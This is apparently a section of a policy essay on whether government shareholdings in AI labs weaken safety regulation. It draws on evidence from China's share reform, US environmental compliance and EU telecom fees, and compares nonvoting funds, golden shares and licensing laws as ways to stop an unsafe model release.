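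Studies disagree about how partial government ownership affects companies. In *Can Politics Tame the Market?*, Mavrovitis and Pal (2025) used China's 2005 share reform as a natural experiment. The reform let investors trade previously untradable shares, many of them state-owned. The partly privatized companies it affected performed significantly worse afterward, which Mavrovitis and Pal attribute partly to the private benefits that those in control continued to enjoy. But *Reluctant privatization* found that, in a large sample of companies in developed countries, larger government stakes were associated with higher stock market valuations relative to similar companies. In 2000, governments were still the largest shareholder or held special voting powers in 62.4% of the privatized firms in that sample.

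High valuations offer little reassurance about safety, because investors may expect the government to favor companies it partly owns. Fortune (2026) describes small investors rushing to guess which company the government would buy into next. It credits the government with lifting many of these companies' share prices, including gains of more than 300% at Intel over a year and 87% at MP Materials since July 2025. Those are raw price changes, and Intel's gain, at least, had several other causes.

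The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* makes a stronger claim than this research supports. It uses "golden share" for any partial stake, and concludes from history that even a minority stake is a powerful means of control when officials also have political influence over the company. The Intel deal gives that claim only limited support, because officials seeking customers for the company relied mostly on tariffs and access to the president.

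### Do governments go easier on companies they own?

A government that owns shares in a company gains when the company grows, so it has a reason to weaken rules that can slow that growth. Axios said OpenAI's proposed gift of a 5% stake would give the government a vested interest in decisions about limiting a release.

The most detailed evidence comes from environmental law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities that provide the same services under the same federal rules. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, and adjusted for differences such as size and location.

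| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules in a given year | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent air violations | 20% more likely |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report results properly | 29% more |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking air rules in a typical year, so a 9% increase is about one percentage point. Public facilities were also slightly less likely to face any penalty for an air violation, or formal action for a water violation, but neither difference was statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro added other kinds of facilities to the air study, the compliance gap was no longer significant.

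They attribute the pattern to politics. A public utility must persuade elected officials to fund better equipment, while a private company can raise its prices more easily. A regulator that fines a public hospital takes money from the taxpayers it is supposed to protect, and the hospital may have legislative allies who can overturn the penalty.

Research on telephone companies bears more directly on the argument about profit. When a new phone company's customers call someone on the old national network, the new company pays the old one a connection fee that a regulator controls. Edwards and Waverman studied these fees in 15 European Union countries from 1997 to 2003. Fees were higher where the government owned more of the old company, which suggests that governments protected their own investments at competitors' expense. The effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the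 government.

A government that owns part of a company may write rules that hurt the company's rivals. The American Action Forum predicts that AI companies would use the government's board seats to lobby for barriers against new competitors. A costly safety rule could keep competitors out while doing little for safety.

### Would a separate fund without votes help?

Kalash would put any public stake in a passive fund separate from the ministries that regulate and buy AI, and would limit or suspend the fund's votes. Independent regulators would write and enforce the safety rules, so the officials who review models would not be responsible for the fund's returns. The economist Lenore Palladino also considers having a public asset manager hold government stakes.

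Making the government's shares nonvoting wouldn't by itself remove the conflict of interest, because the government would still gain from a higher share price. *Equity as Tribute* (Gans, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show how even a completely passive stake can change policy. In the model, a government that owns shares cares more about the company's value and so treats the company better. Sellers expect this, so they accept a lower price. If the company depends heavily on government decisions, officials with enough bargaining power can get the shares for nothing, and they can create that dependence by threatening the company first.

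Gans nonetheless rejects a ban. In his model, governments otherwise care too little about shareholders, and a small stake corrects that. He would cap the government's holding and make it pay at least what the shares would have been worth without its investment. A gift of 5% of OpenAI would not meet that condition. The case for a small stake also depends on the government being too harsh to begin with. If it is already too lenient on AI safety, a stake would make the problem worse by making it care more about shareholders.

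The government's financial incentive to resist safety rules would depend more on the size of its stake than on its voting rights. If a safety delay reduced the value of a $1 trillion lab by 5%, a fund with 5% of the stock would lose $2.5 billion, or about $7 for each US resident. A fund with half the stock would lose about $73 per resident. A $7 loss is unlikely to turn voters against a safety rule, but politicians may care about the total value of a stake even when each resident's share is tiny, as Trump's boasts about the Intel profit suggest.

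A tax on profits creates a similar incentive. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, the government would collect $21 on $100 of a lab's taxable profit, and a 5% stake would give it a claim on about $4 of the remaining $79. Sanders and Schneier cite Norway, where they believe the government's dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. But Norway also taxes oil profits at 78%, so it would depend on oil even if it owned no shares. A tax on AI tokens would likewise raise more money as people used more AI.

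The government can become dependent on a company even without taxing or owning it. *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) warns that if officials see Google's cloud and AI services as essential to American power, they could feel compelled to strengthen the company when they should be limiting it. An equity stake adds to this dependence. It also gives the government a reason to favor particular companies, rather than the whole industry as a general tax would.

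Quartz reported a warning that a government with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong incentive to be lenient on safety rules and to rescue the companies in a crisis. Senator Sanders's bill bars using the fund's money for bailouts. Congress could still pay for a rescue from general revenue, and members whose voters receive dividends from the fund would be under pressure to do so.

### How far these results apply to AI

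Scenarica's Substack essay *The Shareholder's Brake* argues that earlier government holdings are poor guides to AI. It says a government that owns a bank or a carmaker wants the company to be healthy both as regulator and as shareholder, whereas a good AI regulator may have to hold back a product that would be very profitable for the shareholder. This contrast is overstated, since bank regulators often require safety margins that reduce shareholders' returns, and carmakers have to pay for recalls. Still, the conflict may be sharper for a lab whose value depends largely on releasing more capable models.

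The U.S. Steel golden share is the weakest comparison for AI safety oversight because it protects jobs and production. Its holder is supposed to keep the company operating, while an AI safety regulator may need to stop a lab from operating normally. The Granite City case provides no evidence that officials would use a veto to reduce a technical risk.

The environmental results apply only in part. The public facilities in that study belonged entirely to governments, mostly local ones, and their compliance problems came largely from difficulty raising money. A lab with a 5% public stake would still have private managers and investors, so there is little reason to expect funding problems to make it break more rules. The reluctance to impose fines is more relevant, though the effect would be small at 5%. A $1 billion fine would reduce the value of the public's stake by about $50 million, or about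 $500 million if the stake were 50%, while the Treasury would collect the full fine.

Telecoms offer the closest parallel because the regulator's decisions affected the value of the government's own shares. But regulators can adjust connection fees repeatedly, and researchers can compare them across countries. Unsafe AI releases may be rare and impossible to reverse, so the harm might already have happened by the time anyone could measure a regulator's bias. Separating the regulator from the shareholder at the start is therefore more important for AI than it was for telecoms.

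### One president with a veto

Governments can use AI for surveillance, political persuasion and war. If a single official can veto a lab's most important decisions, that official may use the power for political ends, and the lab may give in before any formal veto. The U.S. Steel charter already uses this design, naming Trump personally for as long as he is president.

China has used small shareholdings to gain influence over private companies' decisions. The Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025) summarizes research by Angela Xiao Wu on the state's 1% stakes in technology companies. Private platforms needed access to news, which mostly comes from state-controlled media, and gave up some decision-making power to get it. The shares also limited the companies' ability to profit from international markets. The American government doesn't license news, and the First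 Amendment would restrict similar control over what a model says. But foreign customers might avoid an American lab if they thought the White House could interfere in its decisions.

One reply is that presidents already have this kind of power. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the US government will gradually gain control over frontier labs by combining many policy tools, and will take full ownership only as a last resort. The essay doesn't endorse this outcome. Trump's order cutting Anthropic off from federal work supports the forecast, because the government put the company under severe pressure without owning shares in it.

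The reply is only partly convincing. Anthropic could challenge the government's actions in court because they depended on statutes with limits, and one court found the actions illegal. A president who refused consent under a charter would be using a right that the lab had granted. The lab could still bring a constitutional claim, for instance if the refusal punished its speech, but it would have fewer laws to rely on. The veto would also remain in force even if the lab could do without government customers, whereas a procurement threat would lose its force.

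Congress could give the share to an independent body with a fixed list of reasons for refusing consent. Senator Sanders's bill goes partway by protecting commissioners from removal without cause, but that protection may not hold. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a similar rule for an agency with a single director, and Trump has since fired members of several multimember commissions. A requirement to publish reasons for each refusal would be harder for a president to get around, because anyone could compare those reasons with the list.

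### An unsafe release under three designs

Suppose a lab's own tests show that its new model gives beginners serious help in making a biological weapon, but the lab still plans to sell access to it in two weeks. The table compares a nonvoting public fund, a golden share, and a law that requires a license before release.

| Design | Power to stop the release | If officials want the release to go ahead | Effect on other labs |
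|---|---|---|---|
| Nonvoting fund | Almost none: it could sell its shares or sue the directors | None | None |
| Golden share | Strong, if the charter covers this kind of release and the holder learns of it in time | The holder consents | Only labs that have issued such a share |
| Statutory licensing | Strong, if the agency has the expertise to judge the tests | The agency must approve a model that fails a published standard, which a court might overturn | Every lab the law covers |

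A golden share's usefulness for safety oversight would depend on careful drafting. For example, a veto over publishing model weights wouldn't apply to a lab that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. The holder might also never learn the lab's test results, since a share doesn't normally come with access to them. A licensing law could require the lab to submit those results with its application and make it illegal to release the model without approval.

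Licensing has its own weaknesses. The agency might approve a dangerous model because it lacks skilled staff, or delay a safe one for months. Large labs could lobby for requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. A license for public release wouldn't apply to a model that a lab uses only internally, so the law might also have to cover training and internal use.

A fund could collect returns while a separate licensing agency decides what labs may release. A golden share could then let its holder temporarily block a release in an emergency that the licensing rules don't cover. If each veto expired after 30 days unless the agency confirmed it, the holder could stop the biological-weapons release at once but couldn't keep a lab's product off the market indefinitely for political reasons.
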